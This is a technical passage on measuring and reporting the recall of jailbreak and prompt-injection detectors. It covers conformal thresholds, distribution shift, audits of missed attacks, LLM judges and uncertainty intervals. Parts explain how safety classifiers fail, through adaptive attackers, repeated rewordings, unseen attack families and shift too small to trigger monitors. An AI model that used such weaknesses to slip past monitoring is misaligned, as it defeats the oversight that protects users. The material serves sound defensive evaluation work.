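Across the five rounds, the detector catches 38 of 40 attacks, which exactly meets the 95% target. But when the weak family is left out of the calibration data, the developer would choose a practical threshold and miss a quarter of that family's attacks. When the family is included, the threshold is low enough to catch all the other attacks but flags 30% of harmless prompts. The worst family's recall and the false positive rate in each round are therefore more useful than the average.

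When recall on a family is low, it also helps to calculate what share of benign prompts the detector would have to flag to catch most of that family's attacks. For SAA on Llama-2, catching every attack prompt raised the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%, which some developers might accept. In the running example, catching the weak family's two missed attacks would require a false positive rate of 30%. If the developer changes the threshold in response, the same attacks no longer provide an unbiased test of the new threshold.

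The results depend heavily on what counts as a family. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, average accuracy on the two was 71.1%. Leaving out both reduced it to 44.6%, because each contains prompts very similar to the other's. For jailbreaks and for injections hidden in documents or tool output, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one point. A cautious developer would try both a narrow and a broad grouping. Shared documents and wording can also leak information into the test, so Akhi used different ones for the test prompts.

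The same test is worth running on benign prompts, and it requires no attacks. A developer with prompts from several products or languages can leave out each source in turn, set the threshold from the others and measure the false positive rate on the omitted source.

A developer who buys a detector usually can't complete step 2, because the vendor has already trained it on attacks that may include all five families. Leaving a family out of the calibration set then tests only the threshold. High recall on the omitted family might mean that the detector works well on new techniques, or that the vendor trained it on that family. Attacks invented after the vendor finished training are better evidence, though there will be few of them at first.

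The test also covers only the families that the developer knows about. With eight attacks per family, it can reveal a family that the detector mostly misses, but it can't distinguish 80% recall from 95%. The known families may also have more in common with each other than with a new family, especially if one team or one language model wrote them all. Neither Fomin nor Tehabsim and colleagues tested attackers who study a detector and change their prompts to get past it. Such attackers look for the techniques that the detector misses, so even the lowest recall in a leave-one-family-out test may be too optimistic.

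## Recalibrating a threshold after the inputs change

A developer calibrates a threshold on the inputs available at the time. Later, users make new kinds of requests and attackers switch techniques, so the calibration examples no longer resemble the inputs the classifier receives. The developer can reweight the existing examples if familiar attacks have only become more or less common, but new kinds of attack require new examples, which are hard to find.

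### Weighting old attacks by how common they are now

In the running example, the weak family supplied a fifth of the 40 attacks. Suppose it now makes up half of all real attacks, and the other four families share the rest equally. The ordinary conformal threshold for 90% recall is the fourth-lowest attack score. It misses two of the eight attacks in the weak family and one of the other 32, so its miss rate on the new mix is about 14%.

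Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for such changes by giving each calibration example a weight equal to how much likelier it is now than before:

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{probability density of } x \text{ now}}{\text{probability density of } x \text{ at calibration}}$$

Attacks in the weak family get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the others get 0.125/0.2 = 0.625. Family shares are enough to calculate the weights if the attacks within each family have not changed.

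The proof extends the rank argument behind ordinary conformal thresholds. Imagine seeing the 40 old attacks and one new attack without knowing which is new. If the old attacks are independent draws from a density $p$ and the new one comes from $w \times p$, the probability that attack $i$ is the new one is proportional to

$$w(x_i)\,p(x_i)\prod_{j\ne i}p(x_j) = w(x_i)\prod_{j=1}^{41}p(x_j)$$

The product on the right is the same for every $i$, so it cancels:

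$$P(\text{attack } i \text{ is the new one}) = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{41}w(x_j)}$$

The lowest-scoring attacks that together hold at most a share $\alpha$ of the total weight therefore include the new attack with probability at most $\alpha$. As in hierarchical conformal prediction, an imaginary attack with the lowest possible score stands in for the new attack and carries its weight. The threshold is the highest attack score with at most $\alpha$ of the total weight below it. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

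For a new attack from the weak family, the total weight is 42.5, and the imaginary attack and the lowest-scoring real attack each account for 5.9% of it. Together they exceed 10%, so the threshold has to be the lowest attack score. For a new attack from another family, the second-lowest score would be enough. But the detector doesn't identify a prompt's family, so the developer has to use the lower threshold.

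Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft-wing noise, aiming for intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time. After they changed the mix of test cases, ordinary conformal intervals did so only 82.2% of the time. Weighting raised this to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and used its odds, $\hat{p}/(1-\hat{p})$, as the weights, where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability that an input is new. Estimating weights for an attack threshold would require a sample of recent attacks as well as the 40 old ones.

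### How many examples the weights leave

Uneven weights make the result depend on fewer examples. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The table applies it to the running example with a 90% recall target. As in earlier sections, the lowest-scoring attack has the same score as the 600th-highest-scoring benign prompt, and the second-lowest has the same score as the 300th.

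| Weak family's share of attacks now | Effective number of attacks | Threshold | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 40 | 4th lowest | 0.75% |
| 30% | 37.6 | 2nd lowest | 15% |
| 50% | 25.6 | Lowest | 30% |
| 80% | 12.3 | Lowest | 30% |
| 90% | 9.8 | None | 100% |

These numbers account only for uneven weights. Inputs in the same family also resemble each other, which reduces the information further. In the wing-noise test, weighted conformal results varied about as much as ordinary conformal results from a sample of the effective size, so the formula was a good guide there.

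The method fails for attacks unlike any in the sample. If a sixth family could not have appeared at calibration, its weight would be infinite, and no old attack could represent it. Suppose this family now makes up 20% of attacks. Weighting can still guarantee 90% recall on the other 80%, but the overall guarantee falls to 72%.

### A limit on the damage

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, take a different approach for changes that the developer can't measure. The developer fixes the weights in advance, between 0 and 1, according to how far they trust each example. For independent examples, the loss of average recall below the target is at most

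$$\frac{2\sum_{i=1}^n w_i d_i}{1+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the score distributions of calibration attack $i$ and the new attack. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. If 5% of attacks now come from a new family and the rest are unchanged, the distance is at most 0.05. With equal weights, the bound on the loss is 9.8 percentage points. This bound is pessimistic, because when all the old attacks share one distribution, recall can't fall by more than the distance, which is at most 5 percentage points here.

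Unequal weights help when attacks change gradually. Suppose the developer collected one attack a week for 40 weeks, and each week of age adds 0.01 to the distance. Equal weights give a bound of 40 points. Reducing an attack's weight by 5% for each week of age lowers the bound to 27 points, and a 10% reduction lowers the bound to 17. But with the 10% reduction, the imaginary attack has 10.1% of the total weight, so the developer would have to flag everything to meet a 90% target.

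Fixed weights keep the full guarantee if the attacks turn out to be exchangeable. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is meaningless when the distances are large, and a developer can't estimate those distances for attacks that nobody has seen.

### Detecting a change in the scores

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether a monitor could notice changes from the scores alone, without labels. The monitor uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

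$$D = \max_s |F_{\text{recent}}(s) - F_{\text{reference}}(s)|$$

Leong tested a detector that raises an alarm when the gap between recent scores and a fixed reference sample is unusually large. There were 800 tests, one for each combination of four safety classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes (the latest 100 or 200 scores) and 20 random seeds. Each test used a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests, text that mixed languages or known jailbreaks.

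The monitor raised an alarm in every cell. Leong counted 694 of these alarms (86.8%) as validated detections, meaning that the alarm came after the change began and a matching stream with no change triggered no alarm. The rest failed validation because of false alarms. With the 100-score window, validated alarms came an average of 40 prompts after the change. False alarm rates on the unchanged streams ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across classifiers.

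These were easy changes to detect, because the traffic switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The test also didn't measure whether the classifiers had become less accurate. In a simulation where only some of the inputs changed, the share of changed inputs had to reach 20% before the monitor detected the change at least 80% of the time. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, attackers could all switch to a new family of attacks without visibly moving the score distribution.

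#### Weights that collapse

After an alarm, Leong's system used a version of weighted conformal prediction to try to repair its predictions. For each prompt, it gave a set of possible labels meant to contain the correct one 90% of the time. It estimated the weights by logistic regression on the classifiers' internal representations and limited them to between 0.1 and 10.

For three of the four classifiers (Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma), the regression separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. Every calibration prompt then got the minimum weight of 0.1, so the weighting had almost no effect. Equal weights also produce the maximum effective sample size, 300 out of 300, so here that seemingly ideal value was a sign of failure. Weighting worked better for the fourth classifier, DeBERTa, where it raised the share of sets with the correct label from 39.5% to 78.5% on paraphrased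 prompts.

The representations had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, so a regression could easily separate a few hundred examples by chance. Leong checked this by splitting unchanged prompts into two random groups. For Text-Moderation, the regression sorted its training examples with 94% accuracy but did no better than chance on new ones.

Principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which data vary most, partly fixed the problem. Keeping 32 dimensions raised the share of correct sets on known jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, both shares fell sharply again. Leong didn't test whether the fix worked for the other kinds of change. The method also had no formal guarantee, because the calibration prompts were all harmless and the changed ones all harmful.

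This problem would be worse for a developer with 40 old attacks and 40 new ones, because 80 points in 768 dimensions can almost always be separated perfectly. Weights based on family shares avoid it because they require only a few proportions.

#### Mixed harmless traffic

Varied harmless prompts also triggered the monitor. When Leong replaced the uniform benign prompts with a mixture of five sources, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%.

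A developer can also restore a detector's false positive rate without labelling anything. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a random sample of 2,000 recent prompts contains only 0.2 attacks on average, so the developer can treat them all as benign and reset the threshold at their 20th-highest score. This doesn't show what has happened to recall.

### Updating the threshold after each attack

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid estimating the change at all. Their method adjusts the permitted miss rate after each outcome. For an attack detector, the rule is

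$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate used to set the threshold for attack $t$, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the detector misses that attack and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a 10% target and Gibbs and Candès' step size of 0.005, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.45 percentage points and each catch raises it by 0.05.

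If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the detector flags everything and can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it goes above 1, the detector flags nothing and $\alpha_t$ falls. Because $\alpha_t$ stays within these limits, the misses have to balance out over time. After $T$ attacks,

$$|\text{share missed} - \alpha| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

The bound holds for any sequence of attacks, but it only falls to one percentage point after 18,100 of them. After 40 attacks, it is above 100% and therefore uninformative. A larger step size shrinks the bound faster but makes the threshold swing more widely.

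*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual conformal one because it holds only on average over the stream. If a new family of attacks scored below all 40 calibration attacks, the detector would miss 17 of them in a row before $\alpha_t$ fell far enough for the detector to flag every input.

#### Labels that arrive late or never

The update also requires knowing whether the detector caught each attack. Developers review flagged prompts, but an attack that the detector misses looks like any other unflagged prompt. If only caught attacks enter the formula, $\text{err}_t$ is always zero and the permitted miss rate keeps rising, doubling from 10% to 20% after 200 recorded catches. Adding only caught attacks to the calibration set has a similar effect, since they all score above the threshold.

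Ge, Bastani and Bastani study a similar problem in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2024), where the system sees the true label only if its prediction set contains that label. Their method assumes that the data are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) extends the approach to changing data.

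Late labels can also make the updates overshoot, because the system makes several more predictions before it receives feedback on an adjustment (*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, 2026). The paper includes a dataset of consumer complaints whose labels arrive after 15 or 60 days.

Random checks can supply the missing labels. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns only from inputs it randomly selects for labelling. Over $T$ inputs, it selects a share of about $T^{-1/3}$, or 1% when $T$ is a million. In a test on safety prompts, it sent about 5% of the prompts for labelling. Its prediction sets were somewhat larger than those of Gibbs and Candès' method, which used every label, but Skalse and colleagues found the difference surprisingly small.

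However, their guarantee covers all inputs together, so a system could satisfy it by doing well on ordinary traffic while missing every attack. Purely random checks also find few attacks. In the service described earlier, with a million prompts and five missed attacks a day, labelling a random 1% of prompts would find one missed attack every 20 days on average and require 200,000 labels over that time.

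### Auditing unflagged traffic

A developer can find missed attacks more cheaply by checking high-scoring unflagged prompts more often than low-scoring ones. To correct for the uneven sampling, each attack found counts as $1/\pi_i$ attacks, where $\pi_i$ is the probability of auditing that prompt. If $C$ is the number of attacks caught, the estimates are

$$\hat{M} = \sum_{\text{audited } i}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}, \qquad \text{estimated recall} = \frac{C}{C+\hat{M}}$$

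where $y_i$ is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless prompt. The estimate $\hat{M}$ of missed attacks is right on average as long as every unflagged prompt has some chance of an audit. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, use the same reasoning to estimate the recall of social media moderation. They recommend sampling separately from different ranges of classifier scores to save labelling.

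Suppose the service catches 2,850 attacks in a month and misses 150, with 120 of the misses among the 300,000 highest-scoring unflagged prompts. The developer can audit 30,000 prompts.

| Unflagged prompts | Number | Audited | Missed attacks | Expected number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 300,000 | 27,000 | 120 | 10.8 |
| All others | 29.4 million | 3,000 | 30 | 0.003 |

If the audit finds 11 attacks among the high-scoring prompts, each counts as 11.1 misses, so the estimates are 122 misses and 95.9% recall. The 95% interval for misses in this group is about 61 to 219, and it is wider if the attacks come in families.

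The audit is much less informative about the low-scoring prompts. It found no attacks in a sample of 3,000, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on their attack rate is 0.1%, or about 29,000 attacks among 29.4 million prompts. Recall could then be as low as 9%. The audit therefore gives a good estimate of the attacks that score just below the threshold, but it can't rule out a large family of attacks with low scores.

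Using a language model to label the prompts would make more audits affordable. But if it wrongly labelled one harmless prompt in 10,000 as an attack, it would add about 2,900 false misses to the estimate on average, so people would have to confirm every prompt it labelled as an attack.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, measured the benefit of uneven sampling. Their method divides inputs into groups and, within each group, gives inputs that are more likely to be errors a higher chance of being sampled. With 100 labels on a handwritten-digit dataset, the mean squared error of its estimate was about a ninth of that from random sampling. The improvement was smaller on most other datasets, and sometimes the method did worse than uneven sampling without groups. The lowest error rate they tested was 0.44%,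 whereas about one in 200,000 unflagged prompts in this example is a missed attack.

The developer can also add attacks found in an audit to the calibration set, with weights that correct for how they were sampled. These attacks may reveal a new family of attacks or show that a familiar one has become more common, and weighted conformal prediction requires this information.

### Attackers who respond to the threshold

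Attackers who learn what the detector flags and change their prompts to avoid it break exchangeability. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that weighted conformal prediction normally assumes the new distribution doesn't depend on the calibration data. Skalse and colleagues' guarantee likewise requires a stream of inputs fixed in advance. Gibbs and Candès' bound holds against such attackers, but it requires a label for every attack, and attackers could still force the detector to flag most harmless traffic.

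A developer can still measure recall against a stated attack procedure and amount of effort. Suppose a red team gets 40 harmful requests, chosen at random from a larger collection, and has 200 attempts to get each one past the frozen detector. Each request is one trial, however much the team adapts during its 200 attempts. If the detector catches every attempt on 38 of the 40 requests, the Clopper–Pearson interval for recall against this procedure, on requests of this kind, is 83.1% to 99.4%. The trials have to be independent, so the team can't carry a successful trick from one request to the next.

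The amount of effort an attacker makes matters because a classifier with high recall on single prompts can still be easy to evade through repeated attempts. If each rewording of a request had an independent 5% chance of escaping detection, an attacker who tried 20 rewordings would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

The same kind of procedure can set a threshold if the attackers don't use the threshold. For each request, they try to make the score as low as possible within the effort limit while keeping the prompt harmful, and the developer records the lowest score they reach. If the requests are exchangeable and every trial follows the same procedure, the ordinary conformal rule applies to these scores. The guarantee doesn't extend to attackers with more attempts, better tools or a technique the red team didn't know.

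## Reporting a detection rate with its uncertainty

A developer who reports "95% detected" might have caught 19 of 20 attacks or 1,900 of 2,000. The 95% interval for true recall is 75.1% to 99.9% with 20 attacks and about 94% to 96% with 2,000. Even the exact counts leave out how hard the attacks were and how many harmless prompts the detector flagged in order to catch them. To interpret the percentage, a reader needs to know:

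- how many attacks the developer tested and how many the detector caught
- who or what wrote the attacks, which ones the developer left out, and whether anyone checked that they work
- how many attack families there were, with the counts for each
- what rule and data the developer used to set the threshold, and whether they fixed it before seeing the attack scores
- the false positive rate on benign prompts that played no part in setting the threshold, and where those prompts came from
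- how the developer calculated the interval, and which sources of error it includes.

The counts for each family are especially useful because they let a reader recalculate the interval under other assumptions, even if the developer chose a poor method.

### Reporting in a recent system card

A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model and what safeguards it added. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model's refusal rates on a fixed set of known jailbreaks with 95% confidence intervals, but it gives rates for biology requests to three decimal places without counts or intervals. These rates describe the model's own answers rather than a detector's decisions, but readers need counts or intervals to interpret either kind of rate.

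Astra's safety rate on the most severe biology requests was 0.998. If this is a simple share of prompts, it could mean 499 safe answers out of 500 or 4,990 out of 5,000. The true rate of unsafe answers could plausibly be as high as 1.1% with 500 prompts, but only 0.4% with 5,000. The share of harmless biology requests that were not refused fell from 0.989 for the previous model to 0.978 for Astra, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. Both figures would fit a set of 180 prompts, and the difference would then be two prompts.

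The card reports one of its hacking tests more fully. Astra broke into 10 of 22 pieces of software: four of five runtimes (programs that run other code), five of 14 file parsers and one of three network proxies. A reader can use these counts to calculate a 95% interval of 24% to 68% for the success rate, and can see that success may depend on the type of target. Reporting detection results in the same format would make them easier to interpret.

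OpenAI also reports that the test set for its misuse monitor combines borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real traffic, cases from its investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour that had not appeared in real use. Average recall on this set depends on the proportion of each kind of example, so each kind needs its own counts. The average would be too high if investigators had found their cases through an earlier version of the monitor.

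The way developers choose attacks can also bias comparisons between versions. The known jailbreaks came from attacker models instructed to get past GPT models, and OpenAI warns that earlier models' lower refusal rates are therefore expected. Likewise, if a developer tests a new detector on attacks that beat the old one, part of the apparent improvement will come from that choice. Half of the known jailbreaks came from an attacker that supplied no training data. Separate results for that half would show how well the model resists less familiar attacks.

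### Thresholds and error bars for the Gemini probes

The weighted error that Kramár and colleagues minimised to set each probe's threshold was an average over their validation datasets:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i \times \text{error}_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The researchers gave a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false positives on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. They had originally given missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it after seeing very high miss rates. For the probe design they selected for further tests, the change cut the miss rate on short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised the false positive rate on ordinary short prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. They disclosed the change and published both sets of results, so readers can see its effect.

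The selected probe's overall weighted error of 2.64% hides differences between types of attack. The probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, 26% of attacks spread over several messages and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

The counts are harder to use because they appear in an appendix, apart from the error rates, and some don't match those rates. The appendix lists 1,718 long attacks in the test set. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model tested as a detector, missed 6.06% of long attacks. That matches 14 misses out of 231, but no whole number of misses out of 1,718. The researchers had removed 1,711 long attacks that matched training prompts, which probably explains the smaller number. The 95% interval for the miss rate is about 3% to 10% with 231 attacks, compared with about 5% to 7% with 1,718.

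#### Different error bars on the same chart

The paper's main chart shows 95% error bars for both probes and language models, but they measure different things. Kramár and colleagues ran each language model once, with no random sampling of its answers. Its error bars therefore cover only chance in the test set, using the variance

$$\sum_g \left(\frac{w_g}{\sum_h w_h}\right)^2 \frac{\hat{p}_g(1-\hat{p}_g)}{n_g}$$

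where $\hat{p}_g$ is the error rate on dataset $g$ and $n_g$ is its number of prompts.

For each probe design, they trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. The error bars show how much the test error might change if they trained another 100 copies and chose again. An ordinary bootstrap would keep selecting the same copy, so they fitted a smooth distribution to the copies' validation and test errors. They then drew 20,000 artificial sets of copies from it and recorded the test error of the copy with the lowest validation error in each set.

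The probe error bars show variation between training runs, which is useful for comparing designs. But a company deploys one trained probe, which this variation no longer affects. Its measured recall still depends on which prompts happen to be in the test set, and the probe error bars leave out that uncertainty. The language models' error bars include it but treat every prompt as independent, even though many of the jailbreaks apply the same techniques to the same requests.

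#### Conclusions from wide error bars

The best probe designs beat the simple linear probes in all or nearly all bootstrap samples. Among the best designs, however, the selected probe won in 51% of samples against a probe found by automated search and in 48% against another variant. Kramár and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend a single design, and warned that most points on their chart of cost against error had overlapping intervals.

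This is a sensible reading of the evidence. But the main results table ranks the methods by error and omits the error bars, so someone who read only the table could think the ranking is more precise than it is.

### Attacks that do not work

Developers often use a language model as a judge to decide whether an attack produced a harmful answer. If the judge is wrong, the test set can include prompts that aren't working attacks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two datasets. One dataset contained 330 answers to jailbreak prompts, none of them outright refusals. People labelled 73 of these answers as successful jailbreaks and the other 257 as failures.

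The table shows results for three of the judges, with counts calculated from the published accuracy figures. The last column gives the expected number of failed attacks among 40 prompts the judge accepts. It assumes that 16% of candidate prompts work, the share Sharma and colleagues found in a sample of red-teamers' prompts.

| Judge | Successful jailbreaks recognised | Failures wrongly accepted | Failed attacks among 40 accepted |
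|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 67 of 73 (91.8%) | 10 of 257 (3.9%) | 7 |
| StrongReject | 65 of 73 (89.0%) | 15 of 257 (5.8%) | 10 |
| JailbreakBench | 55 of 73 (75.3%) | 30 of 257 (11.7%) | 18 |

Most candidates fail, so even a judge with a low false positive rate accepts many that don't work. JADES breaks each harmful request into smaller questions, and StrongReject scores answers against a rubric. JailbreakBench uses a single overall verdict, which may help explain its weaker results.

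If 18 of the developer's 40 attacks didn't work and both misses were among the 22 that did, recall would be 20 of 22, or 91%. The Clopper–Pearson interval would run from 71% to 99%, compared with 83% to 99% for 38 of 40. If neither miss were a working attack, the detector would have caught all 22 working attacks.

With only 40 attacks, people can read every answer, and they should do so without knowing which attacks the detector missed. If they checked only the two misses and removed any that didn't work, measured recall could only go up.

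Replacing invalid attacks can also change what a test measures. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) replaced invalid or incomplete attack prompts with valid ones made by a different technique in the same category. This preserves the sample size but gives more weight to techniques that reliably produce valid prompts. A report should include the number of prompts the developer replaced in each family.

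### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A judge's mistakes also distort tests of a whole system, in which the judge decides how often attacks get harmful answers. Let $s$ be the judge's sensitivity, or recall on harmful answers, and $f$ its false positive rate, or one minus its specificity. If the true share of harmful answers is $p$, the measured share is

$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, the standard correction:

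$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

The judge's error rates are themselves estimates. If the developer measured them on $n_s$ harmful and $n_f$ harmless answers, and the main test has $n$ answers, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{s-f}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_f} + p^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{n_s}}$$

Suppose the developer runs 400 new attacks against the whole system and JADES labels 20 of the answers (5%) harmful. With the error rates in the table, the corrected share of harmful answers is 1.3%. The uncorrected margin of error is 2.1 percentage points. Dividing by $s-f$ raises the margin to 2.4 points, and allowing for uncertainty in the judge's error rates raises it to 3.6. The 95% interval is then 0% to 4.9%, compared with 2.9% to 7.1% before the correction.

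With the JailbreakBench judge, the same 5% would give a negative estimate, because the judge's false positive rate is 11.7%. A negative estimate means either the true rate is too low for the judge to measure or the judge's error rates were different in this test.

The second problem affects the MLCommons benchmark. Maple and colleagues compared their automated judges with human labels on 859 responses. The judges passed 16.4% of the violating responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If those rates had applied to the whole benchmark, the judges would have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses, but they flagged only 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks and 11.08% of responses to plain requests. Maple and colleagues warn against treating these rates as precise.

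One likely reason for the mismatch is that plain refusals are easier to judge than borderline answers, so a judge's error rate depends on how many of each a test contains. A developer should measure the judge's errors on a random sample of answers from the same test, preferably within each attack family. The human labels also need checking. Nine people independently labelled 40 of the MLCommons responses and agreed closely on which were violations, but a single person labelled the rest.

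Judge errors can also create false differences between groups. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) tested 12 language models and found that the judge agreed less with a human reviewer on models that were easier to jailbreak. Before correction, jailbreak templates seemed to increase the odds of a harmful answer somewhat more for small models than for large ones. Correcting for judge errors, with an assumed sensitivity of 90% and false positive rate of 1%, nearly eliminated that difference. Pal had not measured either rate, so the result shows only that judge errors could explain most of the difference.

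### Chance extremes among many results

A report that covers many families will usually include some that look unusually weak, even if the detector works equally well on all of them. Suppose true recall is 95% in every family and the attacks are independent. The detector then has a 5.7% chance of missing two or more attacks in a family of eight. The chance that at least one family looks this weak is 26% with five such families and 69% with 20. The developer's weak family could therefore be due to bad luck, although it would be unwise to assume so.

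For the same reason, the best of several detectors tends to look better than it is. A detector with a true recall of 90% has a 22% chance of catching at least 38 of 40 attacks. If ten such detectors are each tested on a separate set of 40 attacks, the chance that at least one does this well is 92%. Testing them all on the same attacks would lower that chance, but the best detector's score would still overstate its recall on average. The developer should test that detector again on new attacks.

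Automated searches make many more comparisons. Kramár and colleagues used the program AlphaEvolve to generate and test about 2,500 probe designs. They believe that much of the large early improvement came from random variation between training runs. Results on separate test data showed that the final designs improved less than they had appeared to during the search.

The Bonferroni correction accounts for multiple intervals by dividing the permitted error among them. To be 95% confident in the lower limits for all five families at once, the developer calculates each limit at 99% confidence. For a family with eight catches out of eight, this reduces the lower limit from 68.8% to 56.2%.

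The correction has to cover every comparison the developer made, including those left out of the report. Pal sent the same jailbreaks through internet connections in five cities to test whether a request's apparent location affected its success. Moscow had the highest success rate for all three models that were tested from every city. If location had no effect, the chance of one city coming first for all three would be 1 in 25. But Pal noticed the pattern only after seeing the data, and a combined test of all the differences between cities gave a p-value of about 0.19. The paper therefore describes the result as something to investigate further, not as an effect.

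### A full report of the running example

Suppose people have checked all the answers in the running example and nobody tuned the attacks against the detector. The developer could then report:

> The detector caught 38 of 40 attacks (95%) at a threshold that flags 20 of 2,000 ordinary, benign user requests (1%). The attacks use five techniques, with eight prompts each, and the detector's training data included none of these techniques. Both missed attacks use the same technique. Without the detector, the model answered all 40 attacks harmfully, according to people who read every answer without knowing the detector's decisions. The developer set the threshold at the 20th-highest score among the benign requests before scoring the attacks. The true false positive rate is probably between 0.6% and 1.5%, but the developer has not yet measured it on new requests. Three of the caught attacks score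 just above the threshold, so raising it to the 15th-highest benign score would reduce the detection rate to 87.5%. Lowering it enough to catch both missed attacks would flag 30% of the benign requests.

The table adds the uncertainty under different assumptions. As before, $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same family.

| What recall refers to | Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
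| New prompts from the same five families, at this threshold | Wilson | 83.5% to 98.6% |
| The same families, at a true false positive rate of 1% | Zhou and Qin's bootstrap | about 82% to 98% |
| Average over all families, $\rho = 0.14$ | Wilson, adjusted for correlation and for having five families | 65.5% to 99.5% |
| Average over all families, $\rho = 0.3$ | Wilson, with the same adjustments | 56.7% to 99.6% |
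| Average over all families, $\rho$ unknown | Beta-binomial model, two different priors | about 71% to 99%, or 58% to 98% |
| The next new family | Ranking of families | No useful interval; up to a 1 in 6 chance that it is harder than all five |
| Attackers who adapt to the detector | None | The test provides no estimate |

The headline detection rate should include the interval that matches the claim, as in "38 of 40 attacks, with a 95% interval of 83.5% to 98.6% for new prompts using the same five techniques." Shortening this to "the detector catches 95% of jailbreaks, plus or minus a few points" would be wrong, because the interval doesn't cover other techniques.

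### Lower bounds for release decisions

A company might release a model only if its misuse detector has high enough recall. If the rule uses measured recall alone, a smaller test makes it easier for a weak detector to pass. Suppose the rule requires a measured recall of at least 95%. A detector with a true recall of 85% would pass about 5% of the time with 40 independent attacks, but 18% of the time with 20.

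A rule based on a lower bound removes this advantage. If the company requires a one-sided 95% lower limit of at least 85%, a detector with a true recall below 85% has at most a 5% chance of passing, however small the test. The running example would barely pass, with a Clopper–Pearson limit of 85.1%.

The main objection is that good detectors can fail too. A detector with a true recall of 95% would meet this requirement only 68% of the time when tested on 40 attacks, but 94% of the time when tested on 100. The company can therefore reject fewer good detectors by paying for a larger test. Under a rule based on measured recall, a company has less reason to pay for one, and the people whom missed attacks could harm bear the risk of a weak detector.

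These figures assume independent attacks. If the release decision depends on average recall across all techniques attackers might use, the bound has to account for families. In the table, every interval for average recall starts at about 71% or lower, so the detector would fail an 85% requirement. To pass, it would need a test with more families.

Whichever recall the rule refers to, the company should fix the required level, the confidence and the method before anyone scores the attacks.
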